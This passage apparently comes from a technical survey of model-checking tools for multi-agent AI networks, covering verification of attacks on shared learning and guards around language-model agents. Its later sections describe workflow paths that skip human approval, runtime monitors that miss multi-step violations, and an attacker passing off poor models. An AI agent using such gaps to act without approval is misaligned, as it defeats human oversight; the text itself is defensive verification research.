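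That result is for a very regular system and a very short formula, which expresses only that an agent can bring the counter to its maximum. In another experiment, the researchers kept the system at about 1,000 states and made the formula longer. Running time grew steadily up to 11 nested conditions, then exponentially from 12 onwards. At 19, every program they used to build the automaton ran out of resources. The parity-game method for infinite traces was also slower than the finite-trace method, often by several orders of magnitude.

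For infinite traces, the researchers compared ATL\*AS with MCMAS-SL[1G] on the scheduling problem. With six processes, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds and MCMAS-SL[1G] took about 17 hours. The comparison may not be entirely fair because the tools may have checked different formulas. The 2015 benchmark tests whether the scheduler has a strategy that keeps every process from waiting forever, but the formula printed for ATL\*AS is true if each process can keep itself from waiting forever. If each tool checked its own formula, part of the gap in running time could be due to the formulas rather than the algorithm.

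ATL\*AS assumes perfect recall and perfect information, which is a more important limitation for SAI because it can't represent a PAIV that fails to recognise a forgery. The researchers faced the same limitation when they modelled two defenders protecting five servers from an attacker. They approximated the defenders' limited view by restricting which actions each defender could take at each level of suspicion. ATL\*AS then calculated that a defence budget of between 10 and 14 units, depending on how the defenders judge suspicion, was enough to stop a server from staying compromised.

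But restricting actions does not restrict the information a strategy can depend on. A defender in this model could still choose to monitor the server under attack before seeing any sign of the attack. Real defenders might therefore need a larger budget than those in the model.

### STV and partial-order reduction

STV (Strategic Verifier), from the Polish Academy of Sciences, is designed for imperfect information. The user writes a text file that describes each agent as a small automaton, along with an ATL formula. The formula may include knowledge operators but can't contain one ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ inside another. The tool looks for memoryless uniform strategies, and its web interface displays the model and any winning strategy.

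Unlike MCMAS, STV stores every state individually, so state-space explosion affects it directly. Kurpiewski, Kamiński and Jamroga (*STV+FLY*, 2024) tested it on Selene, a voting protocol that lets voters deceive someone who tries to coerce them. With six agents, the full model had 81 million states. STV needed 44 minutes to build it and less than a second to check the formula.

The researchers therefore added a search that builds the model *on the fly*, generating states only as needed. On the same problem, it generated 1.1 million states and finished in 14 seconds. For a second formula, which specifies that a voter can get at least one vote for her candidate into the tally, the search handled eight agents, while the ordinary method had stopped at six.

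Both formulas were true in every case that finished. The method should do best on true formulas because the search can stop as soon as it finds a strategy that works. To show that a formula is false, it has to rule out every strategy, so the gains may be much smaller.

STV can also shrink a model by *partial-order reduction*. Suppose ten PAIVs each perform one private update, in any order, and the formula doesn't mention these updates. The full model has a state for every combination of finished and unfinished updates, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Since the order doesn't affect the result, the checker can follow a single order and needs only 11 states.

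The reduced model gives the same verdict as the full one, provided the steps are independent and the formula can't distinguish the two models. The method therefore excludes the operator X ("in the next state"), because a formula using it could depend on how many private steps had taken place. The method helps only when agents act one at a time, because if all ten PAIVs update simultaneously, there are no alternative orders to remove.

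STV can check whether a smaller model written by hand is equivalent to the original, provided the user supplies a table that matches the states of the two models. Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues (2021) explain in *STV+Reductions* that checking such a table takes polynomial time, whereas finding the smaller model automatically is at least as hard as the original verification problem.

### VITAMIN

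Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, criticise MCMAS and STV as hard to extend and hard to use without training in formal methods. Their tool keeps models, logics and search methods in separate modules, so a researcher can add a new logic without rewriting the rest. Experts upload files, and beginners build a model in a web browser by answering questions about the agents, states and actions.

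*A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) describes VITAMIN as a prototype that supports 12 logics. The assumptions about what agents can see and remember vary by module, so a user has to check them for each one.

Ferrando and Malvone chose not to publish benchmarks, arguing that a comparison would be meaningless because VITAMIN could incorporate any rival's method. This argument isn't very convincing, since users still have to run the modules that exist today, and their speed can be measured.

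### PRISM-games and EVE

None of the tools so far handles probabilities the way Ana would need. Probabilities can matter when, as in the earlier inspection game, her PAIV can check only one of two incoming models.

PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, can calculate them. The user describes the agents with rules of the form "if this condition holds, move to these states with these probabilities", and may attach rewards or costs. The tool's logic, rPATL, adds probabilities to ATL. For example, ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩P≥0.99[G ¬*harm*] means that Ana's PAIV can keep the probability of harm to at most 1%, whatever the others do.

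Version 3, from 2020, supports agents that move simultaneously and choose at random. In the inspection game, it would find that Ana's PAIV can do no better than even odds in each round. It computes such values by starting from a rough estimate for every state and repeatedly improving it. It assumes that all players can see the current state.

EVE instead drops ATL's assumption that everyone outside the coalition is a potential enemy. The goal of Ben's PAIV, for example, is probably just good predictions for Ben. The user gives each agent its own goal as a temporal formula, and EVE decides whether the agents have any Nash equilibrium and whether a property holds in some or all of the equilibria. Like ATL\*AS, EVE relies on parity games and assumes that agents see everything.

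EVE considers only strategies without random choices, so its answers can be confusing. The inspection game, for example, has no equilibrium in such strategies, because each side can beat any fixed plan the other adopts. The claim "Ana's predictions stay good in every equilibrium" is therefore true, but only because there are no equilibria. A user should always check first that one exists.

### UPPAAL and abstraction

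UPPAAL is a mature tool for systems where timing matters. The user draws each component as a diagram of states and transitions with clocks, which can specify, for example, that a PAIV waits at most five seconds for a reply. The standard version checks temporal properties, such as whether something bad can ever happen, but can't express what a coalition can force. Other tools in the UPPAAL family handle timed games. Researchers have used UPPAAL and STV on models of SAI.

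EasyAbstract4Uppaal is an add-on that makes UPPAAL models smaller by *abstraction*. The user chooses variables to leave out, and the tool merges the states that differ only in those variables. The merged states may disagree about what can happen next, and there are two ways to deal with this:

- A *may-abstraction* keeps a transition if at least one of the merged states has it. The smaller model can do everything the original can, and perhaps more.
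- A *must-abstraction* keeps a transition only if all the merged states have it. The smaller model can do only things that the original can also do.

Suppose Ana's PAIV can train only when her phone's battery is above 20%, and the user removes the battery level from the model. The PAIV can then always train in the may-abstraction but never in the must-abstraction.

For properties that must hold on all paths, a verdict of "true" carries over from the may-abstraction to the original model. If Ana's good predictions never turn poor in a model with extra paths, they never turn poor in the original. A verdict of "false" doesn't carry over, because the failure might occur only on an extra path. With the must-abstraction, "false" carries over because the path that breaks the property also exists in the original, but "true" does not.

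Applying this rule unchanged to strategic ability would be a mistake, because the may-abstraction gives Ana's PAIV an action that it doesn't always have. The formula ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩F *good* could therefore be true in the abstraction and false on a phone with a flat battery.

For a "true" verdict to carry over safely from an abstraction to the full system, the abstraction must give the opponents every action they might have and the coalition only the actions it certainly has. The reverse makes a "false" verdict safe to carry over. Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues extended MCMAS with an abstraction method for Strategy Logic that can answer "undefined", like the method described earlier for agents with perfect recall. *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) replaces an agent's surroundings with a smaller module that keeps every path of the original, so a strategy that works against the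 module also works in the full system.

### How to choose

The largest cases in the table come from different problems and different computers, so they show roughly what each tool has handled but can't be used to rank the tools. A dash means no comparable figure is given.

| Tool | Logic | Information assumed | Probabilities | Largest case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | ATL, CTL, knowledge | Imperfect, but uniform strategies only on request | No | About 10¹² states | Version 1.3.0, ageing interface |
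| MCMAS-SLK | Strategy Logic, knowledge | Imperfect, no memory | No | 9.4 million reachable states | Experimental |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | One-goal Strategy Logic | Perfect, with recall | No | About 100,000 reachable states | Experimental |
| STV | ATL without nesting, knowledge | Imperfect, no memory | No | 81 million states | Experimental, extended in 2024 |
| VITAMIN | 12 logics by 2025 | Depends on the module | Depends on the module | 50 states, 11-agent coalition | Prototype, in use in 2026 |
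| ATL\*AS | ATL\* | Perfect, with recall | No | Over 3 million states (finite traces) | Research code from 2025 |
| PRISM-games | rPATL | Perfect | Yes | — | Version 3 dates from 2020 |
| EVE | Temporal goals in equilibrium | Perfect, with recall | No | — | Research tool from 2018 |
| UPPAAL with EasyAbstract4Uppaal | Temporal logic with clocks | Not applicable | Not in standard queries | — | Mature tool with a research add-on |

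For most questions about PAIVs, the choice of model checker should depend on what the agents can see. If an attack relies on deception, as attacks with forged models do, the natural candidates are STV and MCMAS with uniform strategies switched on. STV is probably better when agents act independently and partial-order reduction can help. MCMAS is better when a system has many similar parts that decision diagrams can compress, or when the question is about what several agents know about one another.

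If the odds of an attack matter, PRISM-games is the obvious choice, but the user then has to assume that Ana's PAIV sees the whole state. An SAI network combines probabilities with hidden information, and none of the tools in the table is an established solution for large systems with both. One practical compromise is to check the deception in STV and the odds in PRISM-games, with separate models, but neither model would cover an attack that depends on both hidden information and probabilities.

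### Agents that contain neural networks

No tool in the table accepts a trained neural network or a language model as input. The user has to replace it with something simpler, such as a variable that represents whether Ana's predictions are good or poor, and the verdict then applies to that replacement.

Some specialised tools do take a neural network as input. Imperial College London's *Software* lists NSVerify, from 2018, which checks what states an agent controlled by a neural network can reach. RNSVerify, from 2019, extends this to recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Two versions of VenMAS followed in 2020, one for a single agent in an unpredictable environment and one for several agents that each perceive the world through a neural network.

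VenMAS translates the network into a set of equations and inequalities. It works with ReLU networks, whose basic units output *y* = max(0, *x*): they pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If *M* is a number larger than any value that *x* can take in either direction, four inequalities describe such a unit exactly:

> *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≤ *M*δ, *y* ≤ *x* + *M*(1 − δ), where δ is 0 or 1.

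The inequalities force *y* to equal *x* when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all the inequalities and break the required property. If none exist, the property holds.

Each unit adds a yes-or-no choice, and each time step needs a fresh copy of the network. A network with 100 units that runs for ten steps produces up to 1,000 choices, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations in the worst case. Solvers can rule out most of these without trying them, but this growth is why VenMAS checks properties over a limited number of steps. Such a check can't prove that Ana's predictions will stay good forever.

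Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues extended the approach in 2020 to a version of ATL with a limited number of steps, and tested it on aircraft that use neural networks to avoid collisions. Yan, Kwiatkowska and colleagues have combined neural perception with the probabilistic games behind PRISM-games. Their model has two agents, each of which uses a network to turn its observations into symbols and then chooses its actions based on those symbols. These exceptions involve much simpler systems than a city full of PAIVs, and they don't cover language models, which use a different and far larger type of network.

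A language model can still help with verification. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B propose strategies as short lists of if-then rules. VITAMIN checked each proposal and, if the proposal failed, sent an explanation back to the language model. The largest case had 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents, and took about 200 seconds. An older tool, which searched systematically through the possible rules, timed out at 14 states.

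The combined system gave the right result in 92% of 1,411 test cases, not counting 51 in which the language model's output was cut off or unreadable. VITAMIN rejected the language model's 41 faulty strategies, so none of them could pass as a guarantee. In another 72 cases the system found no strategy although one might have existed, so its failure to find one does not prove that none exists. VITAMIN verifies the proposed strategy, not Qwen itself, so the method would not verify a PAIV that ran on a language model and could depart from the strategy.

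## What the published checks of Social AI show

Two published studies apply model checkers to SAI, both with authors at the Polish Academy of Sciences. In 2023, Kurpiewski and colleagues used STV to work out what an attacker could force in a small network of PAIVs. In 2024, Jamroga and colleagues used UPPAAL to check what happens on every path, without considering strategies. Both papers include their formulas, and the first also includes code for each kind of agent, so readers can compare the written conclusions with what the checkers established, and the two don't always match.

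### A PAIV made of counters

In the 2023 study, a PAIV is a small automaton with three phases, in which it gathers data, learns from them, and shares the result with its neighbours. The description uses a few whole-number counters in place of traffic records and a machine-learning model. The most important counter is *quality*, which ranges from 0 to 2.

When Ana's PAIV gathers data, each step adds one unit, up to two. When it stops, the code labels the data as incomplete, complete or excessive, depending on the amount. In the learning phase, each training step adds to another counter. A total of 1 counts as proper training and raises quality by one. A total of 0 counts as undertraining and 2 or more as overtraining, and either one lowers quality by one unless quality is already zero. The PAIV may also skip gathering, learning or both.

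The size of each training step depends on the label, and the printed code has an odd consequence:

| Units gathered | Label | Added per training step | Possible totals | Can training be proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | incomplete | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | Yes, after one step |
| 1 | complete | 2 | 0, 2 | No |
| 2 | excessive | 3 | 0, 3 | No |

A PAIV with complete data goes straight from 0 to 2, which counts as overtraining. Only a PAIV that starts gathering data and stops with none can train properly. This is probably a slip, since Kurpiewski and colleagues write that insufficient data may mean more training. The diagram beside the code contains it too. PAIVs can still reach high quality by the wrong route, so the slip may not affect the verdicts. But a model checker does not detect this kind of mismatch between a formal model and its designers' intentions.

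In the sharing phase, the PAIVs form a ring. Each receives a model from the one before it and sends its own to the one after it. Odd-numbered PAIVs receive first and even-numbered ones send first, so they don't all wait for one another. Afterwards, a PAIV can wait or return to learning.

The study gives three different accounts of what happens when Ana's PAIV receives a model:

- According to the text, her PAIV can accept or reject the model, and if it accepts, it ends up with the higher of the two qualities.
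- According to a comment in the code, it ends up with the average.
- The code itself replaces her PAIV's quality with the sender's and has no option to reject.

If Ana's PAIV has quality 2 and the incoming model has quality 0, the result is 2, 1 or 0, depending on the rule. The difference matters for security. A poor model can never lower anyone's quality under the rule in the text, so an attacker can at most withhold help. But under the rule in the code, one bad model wipes out everything Ana's PAIV has learned.

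### The two attackers

The *man in the middle* is an extra agent that neither gathers data nor learns. It can intercept a model sent by an honest PAIV and pass it to any PAIV, but it can't alter the model. For example, it could intercept a model that Ana's PAIV sent to Ben's and deliver it to Carla's or back to Ana's.

The *impersonator* is a PAIV, say Ben's, that malicious code has taken over. It doesn't gather data or learn either, but it takes its turn in the ring. Before each transfer, it picks a quality of 0, 1 or 2 for the model it will send. This is meant to let it pass off poor models as good ones.

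The printed code doesn't represent this trick, because it stores a single quality number for each PAIV and so can't distinguish claimed quality from actual quality. If Ben's compromised PAIV reports a quality of 2, the code gives Ana's PAIV a quality of 2, and the false number improves her predictions. In the code, the impersonator can do harm only by sending a model with a low claimed quality. A formal model of the forgery would need to store the two qualities separately.

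### What STV reported

The researchers checked two formulas for each attack. In both, *I* is the intruder, *q*ᵢ is the quality of PAIV *i*, and *k* is a quality threshold. They don't define *shared*, but it presumably becomes true once the PAIVs have exchanged models.

> φ1 = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(*shared* → *q*ᵢ ≤ *k* for every *i*)
>
> φ2 = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(*shared* → *q*ᵢ ≤ *k* for at least one *i*)

φ1 is true if the intruder can keep every PAIV at or below the threshold, and φ2 is true if it can always keep at least one there. STV returned false for φ1 and true for φ2 in every case that finished.

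| Attack | Agents | States | Transitions | Time to build the model | Time to check φ1 | Time to check φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator | 2 | 886 | 2,007 | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s |
| Impersonator | 3 | 79,806 | 273,548 | 28 s | 151 s | 202 s |
| Impersonator | 4 | 6,538,103 | 29,471,247 | 1,284 s | 5,061 s | 5,102 s |
| Impersonator | 5 | 93,581,930 | 623,680,431 | 7,845 s | 25,828 s | 25,916 s |
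| Man in the middle | 3 | 23,966 | 67,666 | 12 s | 21 s | 33 s |
| Man in the middle | 4 | 4,798,302 | 20,257,664 | 875 s | 3,810 s | 3,882 s |
| Man in the middle | 5 | 71,529,973 | 503,249,452 | 5,688 s | 19,074 s | 20,103 s |

For the largest case it completed, STV took over two hours to build the model and about seven hours to check each formula, on a server with 96 processors and 991 GB of memory. Runs with six agents exceeded the eight-hour limit for both attacks. Kurpiewski and colleagues call these results a serious achievement for an NP-hard problem, which seems fair. STV used fixpoint approximation, which can be inconclusive but here always gave an answer.

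In the table, adding a third agent under the impersonator attack multiplies the number of states by 90, and adding a fourth multiplies it by 82, but adding a fifth multiplies it by only 14. Growth slows in the same way under the man-in-the-middle attack. The study doesn't explain the slowdown, which could mean that the five-agent models differ from the smaller ones in some way other than size.

### What the verdicts mean

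In the preprint, Kurpiewski and colleagues concluded that "the design guarantees that at least one good quality PAIV will be achieved", even under attack. In the conference proceedings, they wrote more carefully that the intruder "cannot disrupt all PAIVs" even with its best attack. This wording fits the formulas better, but it too is easy to misread.

If φ1 is false, then whatever the intruder plans, the other agents have at least one way to act that lifts some PAIV above the threshold. That is a possibility and not a guarantee, the same gap that separates an attacker who can't force harm from a defender who can force safety. A guarantee would require one of two further results:

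- Some PAIV exceeds *k* on every path, whatever anyone does.
- The honest PAIVs, *H*, have a strategy that ensures it, i.e. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F(*q*ᵢ > *k* for at least one *i*).

The researchers report neither check. The first result fails in the printed code if quality starts at zero. Every honest PAIV can skip gathering and learning, exchange worthless models with its neighbours, and then wait forever. If the intruder contributes nothing better, no PAIV ever becomes good. The second result is more plausible. It is also more useful, because it would give designers a strategy to build into the PAIVs.

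The verdict on φ2 is also weaker than it sounds. The intruder can ensure that some PAIV is always at or below the threshold, but it could be Ana's after one exchange and Ben's after the next. To find out whether the intruder can single out Ana, one would have to check ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(*shared* → *q*_Ana ≤ *k*).

The study also does not give the value of *k*. The code never lets quality exceed 2, so φ1 would be true automatically if *k* were 2 or more. Since STV found φ1 false, *k* must have been 0 or 1. If it was 0, the intruder can always keep some PAIV useless, but if it was 1, the intruder can only keep some PAIV short of the best possible quality.

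A more serious problem is that the impersonator results seem to contradict each other in the smallest case. With two agents, one of them an impersonator, there is only one honest PAIV. If the formulas cover honest PAIVs only, as the text suggests, then "every PAIV" and "at least one PAIV" both mean that single PAIV, so φ1 and φ2 must have the same verdict. The study lists one as false and the other as true.

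The most likely explanation is that the formulas also cover the impersonator's own quality. In that case φ2 is trivially true for any number of agents, because the impersonator can always set its own quality to 0. The verdict on φ2 would then provide no evidence that impersonation harms anyone else. The two-agent verdict on φ1 would even be evidence against such harm, since it would mean that the impersonator can't hold down its only victim's quality.

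The man-in-the-middle results don't have this problem, because that attacker isn't one of the numbered PAIVs. They are therefore the study's best evidence that an attack can hinder its victim, although the effect still depends on *k* and on which merging rule STV applied.

### A check of one fixed attack

A smaller experiment from 2023 avoids the problem with the impersonator. In *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Kim translated the STV model into UPPAAL's language by hand to demonstrate the abstraction tool EasyAbstract4Uppaal. UPPAAL can't search for an attacker's strategy, so they chose one in which the impersonator always shares a model of the lowest quality.

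If this attack succeeds on every path, the attacker has a winning strategy. If it fails on some path, a different attack might still work.

The formula explicitly excludes the impersonated PAIV. It is true if, at every moment on every path, at least one other PAIV either has quality below 2 or isn't in its waiting state. So a PAIV that is still training counts as "compromised", however good its model is. The formula is false only if all the honest PAIVs are waiting at once with top quality. The target of 2 suggests that *k* was 1 in the earlier study, since a PAIV misses this target exactly when its quality is at most 1.

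Without abstraction, Jamroga and Kim checked a model of four honest PAIVs and one attacker, which had about 21 million states and took 123 seconds. After removing every variable except quality from the PAIVs, they reached seven agents. Here each extra agent multiplies the number of states by about 50, without the sudden slowdown in the STV figures. They report sizes and running times for the check but not the verdict, so their results show how large a model the method can handle but don't confirm that the attack works.

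### From strategies to paths

Jamroga and colleagues designed their 2024 study to address the limits of the first one. They judged that checking strategic ability was feasible only for very simple models. They checked temporal properties instead, which take less computation, giving up some expressive power so that they could use richer models.

With this choice, a "true" verdict on a formal model that contains an attacker means that every path leads to a good outcome, so nothing that attacker can do will prevent it. A "false" verdict is hard to interpret because it shows that some path fails, but not whether the attacker caused the failure or whether the honest PAIVs could have avoided it.

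The researchers built 27 families of models by combining three options for each of three features:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Network | A ring; a tree, in which models travel down from a root; a reversed cascade, in which each PAIV receives from all those with lower numbers and then sends to those with higher ones |
| Merging rule | The minimum, average or maximum of the two qualities |
| Attacker | None, man in the middle, or impersonator |

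The three merging rules remove the ambiguity in the 2023 study, but other changes make it risky to apply a verdict from one study to the other, even for a ring with the same attacker. In the 2024 models, training without data leaves quality unchanged, whereas in the 2023 code it can lower quality. Odd-numbered PAIVs in the ring now send before they receive, the reverse of the earlier order. The 2024 formulas concern average quality, while the 2023 formulas concern each PAIV separately.

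A *deadlock* is a state in which no component can do anything. To rule out deadlock, the researchers wanted to verify that some PAIV always returns to its waiting state, where it can at least keep waiting. The paper's formula is AG(*false* ⇒ AF *wait*), where *wait* means that at least one PAIV is waiting. Since *false* never holds, this formula is true of every system, including one that deadlocks immediately.

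Jamroga and colleagues' own copy of the paper has the same formula, so the conference's typesetters didn't introduce the mistake. It is probably only a misprint, because the paper reports that the property failed in a few very small networks, and a formula that is always true can't fail. The researchers probably checked AG(*true* ⇒ AF *wait*), which matches their description. The exact formula should be in the model files they published.

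The formula AF(*average quality* > 0) is true if, on every path, the PAIVs' average quality rises above zero at some point. This is a very modest version of SAI's promised benefit. The formula was false in every case studied, including those without an attacker, and UPPAAL quickly found counterexamples.

The paper doesn't give these counterexamples, but its description of the agents suggests a simple one. Each PAIV may skip gathering and learning, so all of them can share models of quality zero and then wait. The minimum, average and maximum of two zeros are all zero, and neither attacker has to raise the quality. A path of this kind makes the formula false in all 27 families.

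The result therefore shows very little about gossip learning or security, only that the design, as modelled, doesn't require anyone to learn. This might matter in a real network, because Ana's PAIV could stop training when her battery is low and rely on everyone else's work. If many PAIVs did the same, the shared model would get worse. But the checker only found a possibility that the researchers had put into the formal model themselves.

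**Do they get better if everyone learns properly?** The last formula leaves out idle PAIVs. If *flawless* means that the most recent training of every honest PAIV was proper, it is:

> AG(*flawless* ⇒ AF(*flawless* ⇒ *average quality* > 0))

The part inside AF is true whenever *flawless* is false, so a run also satisfies the formula if some PAIV later trains badly. The formula excludes only runs in which every honest PAIV is always counted as properly trained and the average stays at zero forever. UPPAAL verified the formula for nearly all the networks. The exceptions appear to have been networks with a single AI agent and an impersonator, but the paper's sentence about them is inconsistent.

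This is the most encouraging result in the two studies, because it holds in networks with either attacker and under all three merging rules. The requirement is still weak, because the average can be above zero even when an attack ruins Ana's predictions and leaves Ben's intact. The formula also requires every honest PAIV to train properly, which is a lot to expect of a network of volunteers' phones.

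### What abstraction gained

Without abstraction, the 2024 study reached four agents, one fewer than the STV study. It did so on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, though, so the difference may have more to do with the computers than with the methods. The researchers then used two abstractions. A1 removes the variables that record how complete the data were and how training ended. A2 also removes the amount of data and the training total. For a ring that merges by averaging and has no attacker, the number of states fell dramatically:

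| Agents | Full model | With A1 | With A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,832 | 81 | 53 |
| 3 | 363,013 | 625 | 327 |
| 4 | 25,216,704 | 4,851 | 1,995 |
| 5 | out of memory | 37,790 | 12,014 |
| 8 | out of memory | 19,059,651 | 2,724,787 |
| 9 | out of memory | out of memory | 16,672,836 |
| 10 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

The deadlock check reached eight agents with A1, and the flawless-learning check reached nine with A2. Both used may-abstractions, so their "true" verdicts also hold for the full model.

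The formula for flawless learning refers to the variable that records how training ended, but A2 removes that variable. Jamroga and colleagues don't explain how UPPAAL could then evaluate the formula. They may have kept the variable in some form or checked a modified formula. Until someone settles this from the model files, the results for up to four agents are safer to cite because they don't depend on the abstraction.

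### Trust topologies and later work

In both studies, the network determines whose models reach Ana's PAIV. In *Trust topologies in verification of social explainable AI*, Jamroga, Kurpiewski and colleagues proposed adding a *trust topology*, a separate directed graph with an arrow from one PAIV to another if the first accepts the second's messages. Ana's PAIV might accept models from Carla's but not from Ben's, even if Ben's is next to it in the network.

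This could make the formal models more realistic, since the printed STV code has no way to reject a model. It would also let designers compare trust topologies before building anything. Nobody knows in advance which PAIV an attacker will compromise, so a useful check would have to consider each in turn.

A map of *n* PAIVs has *n*(*n* − 1) possible arrows, each present or absent, so three PAIVs allow 2⁶ = 64 trust topologies and five allow 2²⁰, or just over a million. Each check takes several hours, so researchers could test only a few candidates. The idea has little scope in a simple ring anyway, because a PAIV that rejects its only supplier has to learn alone. Jamroga and colleagues therefore planned to study more complex networks as well.

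*Trust Topologies in Verification of Social Explainable AI* described the work as in progress and gave no verification results. In a November talk with the same title, Kurpiewski (2023) still listed the formal models, the properties and their verification as goals. The 2024 study doesn't use trust topologies.

No check of SAI seems to have been published since then, though research on abstraction has continued with a different application. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to systems with real-time constraints and tested it on a simplified model of Estonian voting.

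A closely related question also appears to be open for social media. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and information integrity, considers whether a group of *k* fake accounts can force an outcome whatever a platform's moderators do. This is a natural question for ATL, but the survey reports no work on it.

### What the formal models leave out

Kurpiewski and colleagues call their results preliminary. They say they did not set out to verify any particular machine-learning procedure, and that their approach may leave many details out of the formal model. Jamroga and colleagues write that their two attackers are not "a complete threat analysis", and they hoped to add others.

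The most important simplification is probably the quality counter. It is a single number, so it can't represent a model that is excellent for one driver and useless for another. In the formal models, proper training raises quality by a fixed amount, and merging follows a rule the researchers chose. Whether Ana's PAIV improves when it averages its model with Ben's is an empirical question about their journeys and their learning algorithm. It might not improve if Ana drives in the north and Ben in the south, even when both PAIVs are honest and well trained.

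The checks also cover only resistance to attack and eventual benefit. They don't cover privacy, because the formal models contain no personal data to infer. Nor do they cover explainability, accountability, human control or appropriate reliance, which all involve people, because neither study models any. Every agent in these networks is either a PAIV or an attacker, so Ana can't reject a route, misunderstand an explanation or switch off her PAIV.

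## The case for guarding the actions of language-model agents

The published checks of SAI reduce each PAIV to a few counters. That may be acceptable for a small program that predicts traffic, but a personal agent built today would probably run on a large language model. Such an agent reads requests in ordinary language and carries them out by calling *tools*, such as a map service, a calendar or a payment system. Nobody can list the states and transitions of a language model with billions of parameters, and the model may act differently when the same request is phrased in two ways.

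Some researchers advise against trying to verify the language model itself. They assume that it might output anything, and they verify the ordinary software around it: the workflow, the tools and the rules for using them. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, compare this approach to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which fall by gravity when active control fails. They argue that safety training and monitoring a model's reasoning both depend on properties of the model that nobody can verify. A guard around the model doesn't depend on those properties, so it should keep working if Ana's PAIV switches to a more capable model or if an attacker manipulates the current one.

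### The model as an unrestricted choice

Suppose Ana's PAIV can pay for parking, but she wants it to pay only after she approves. At each step, the language model returns one of three actions: *ask* Ana for approval, *pay* or *wait*. The surrounding software, or *framework*, records whether the PAIV has an unused approval from Ana and determines what each action does.

| State | Model returns *ask* | Model returns *pay* | Model returns *wait* |
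|---|---|---|---|
| not approved | Moves to *approved* if Ana agrees, otherwise no change | Framework refuses, no change | No change |
| approved | Stays in *approved* if Ana agrees again, otherwise moves to *not approved* | Money goes out, moves to *not approved* | No change |

The rule is AG(*payment* → *approved*), where *payment* means money goes out and *approved* means an unused approval is on record when it does. A checker goes through all six combinations of state and action. Money goes out in only one, and an unused approval is on record there, so the rule holds for every sequence of actions. The check assumes nothing about which action the model takes. In ATL terms, the language model is an opponent, and the framework enforces the rule against all its strategies.

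If the designers forget to cancel the approval after a payment, the PAIV could ask once and pay twice, and the checker would return the path *ask*, *pay*, *pay*. The framework must also record what Ana approved. If it stores only "yes", her approval of a €3 ticket would also allow a payment of €300.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their code represents the language model as an empty procedure, so the proof must hold for every action the model could return. The proof shows that a detailed description of the framework and a simple machine like the one in the table start in matching states, and that every step of the detailed description corresponds to a step of the simple machine, with a matching effect on the outside world. By induction, the framework can't break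 a rule that the simple machine obeys.

The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the framework. If Ana's PAIV could also pay through an unguarded browser window, the proof would not cover those payments. The guarantee doesn't cover operating system faults either, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well.

### Checks before deployment

Many developers already define an agent's workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a call to a tool or a request for human approval, and the arrows show which steps can follow it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts this graph from four popular agent frameworks and checks it without running the agent. This has an advantage over the model checkers described earlier because developers don't have to write a formal model by hand.

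One check looks for paths that bypass human approval. The program deletes every human-approval node from the graph, then searches from the start for any remaining path to a sensitive tool. Suppose Ana's PAIV normally asks her before paying, but a developer has added a shortcut that skips her approval when the car park is nearly full. The search still reaches the payment tool through the shortcut, and the program reports that path.

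Agentproof also checks rules about order. Like ATL\*AS, it turns each rule into an automaton and combines it with the graph. A 12-node workflow and a two-state automaton give at most 24 combinations. Xavier and colleagues compared this exhaustive search with ten random simulated runs of each workflow. The search found every forbidden-tool violation that the runs found. It also found an email workflow that could skip human review, which the runs happened to miss.

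They tested the program on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten failed a policy that requires human approval. These figures don't show how common such faults are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included mistakes. The approval check is also weaker than the one above. It only looks for a human node somewhere in the graph, so a workflow could pass with an approval step on a branch unrelated to payments.

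Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, and the test workflows had at most 12 nodes. Writing the right rule is harder. One of the published examples, meant to ensure that software deployments are approved, requires an approval at some point *after* each deployment, so a workflow that deploys software before getting approval would pass.

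*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) also represents the agent as a state machine, with about 120 states, in which the language model makes unrestricted choices. It provides 23 rule templates in temporal logic. One forbids an agent from deleting something and later sending an email, and another requires human approval immediately before any high-risk tool call.

Fang defines the problem as checking all possible runs, which would be done before deployment, but the main experiment checked recordings of finished runs. On 15 scenarios, checking the recordings against temporal rules was 86.67% accurate, while a simpler method that checked each action separately was 80% accurate. The difference was one scenario and was not statistically significant. Fang's runtime monitor, which could have stopped an agent in time, scored only 6.67% because the violations unfolded over more steps than it tracked. The study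 therefore provides little evidence that temporal rules improve on simple ones, and none about verification before deployment.

### Checks while the agent runs

A graph drawn in advance can't describe an agent that plans as it goes. For such agents, researchers use a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action just before it happens.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing the monitor's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent tries to make a bank transfer (the trigger) to someone who isn't a verified family member (the condition), the monitor might ask Ana to confirm it (the response). The monitor can also stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the language model to reconsider.

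Wang and colleagues tested the rules in three settings:

- An agent that writes and runs code received 750 risky instructions. Leaving out two categories in which its code turned out not to contain the risky feature, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run, or about 91%.
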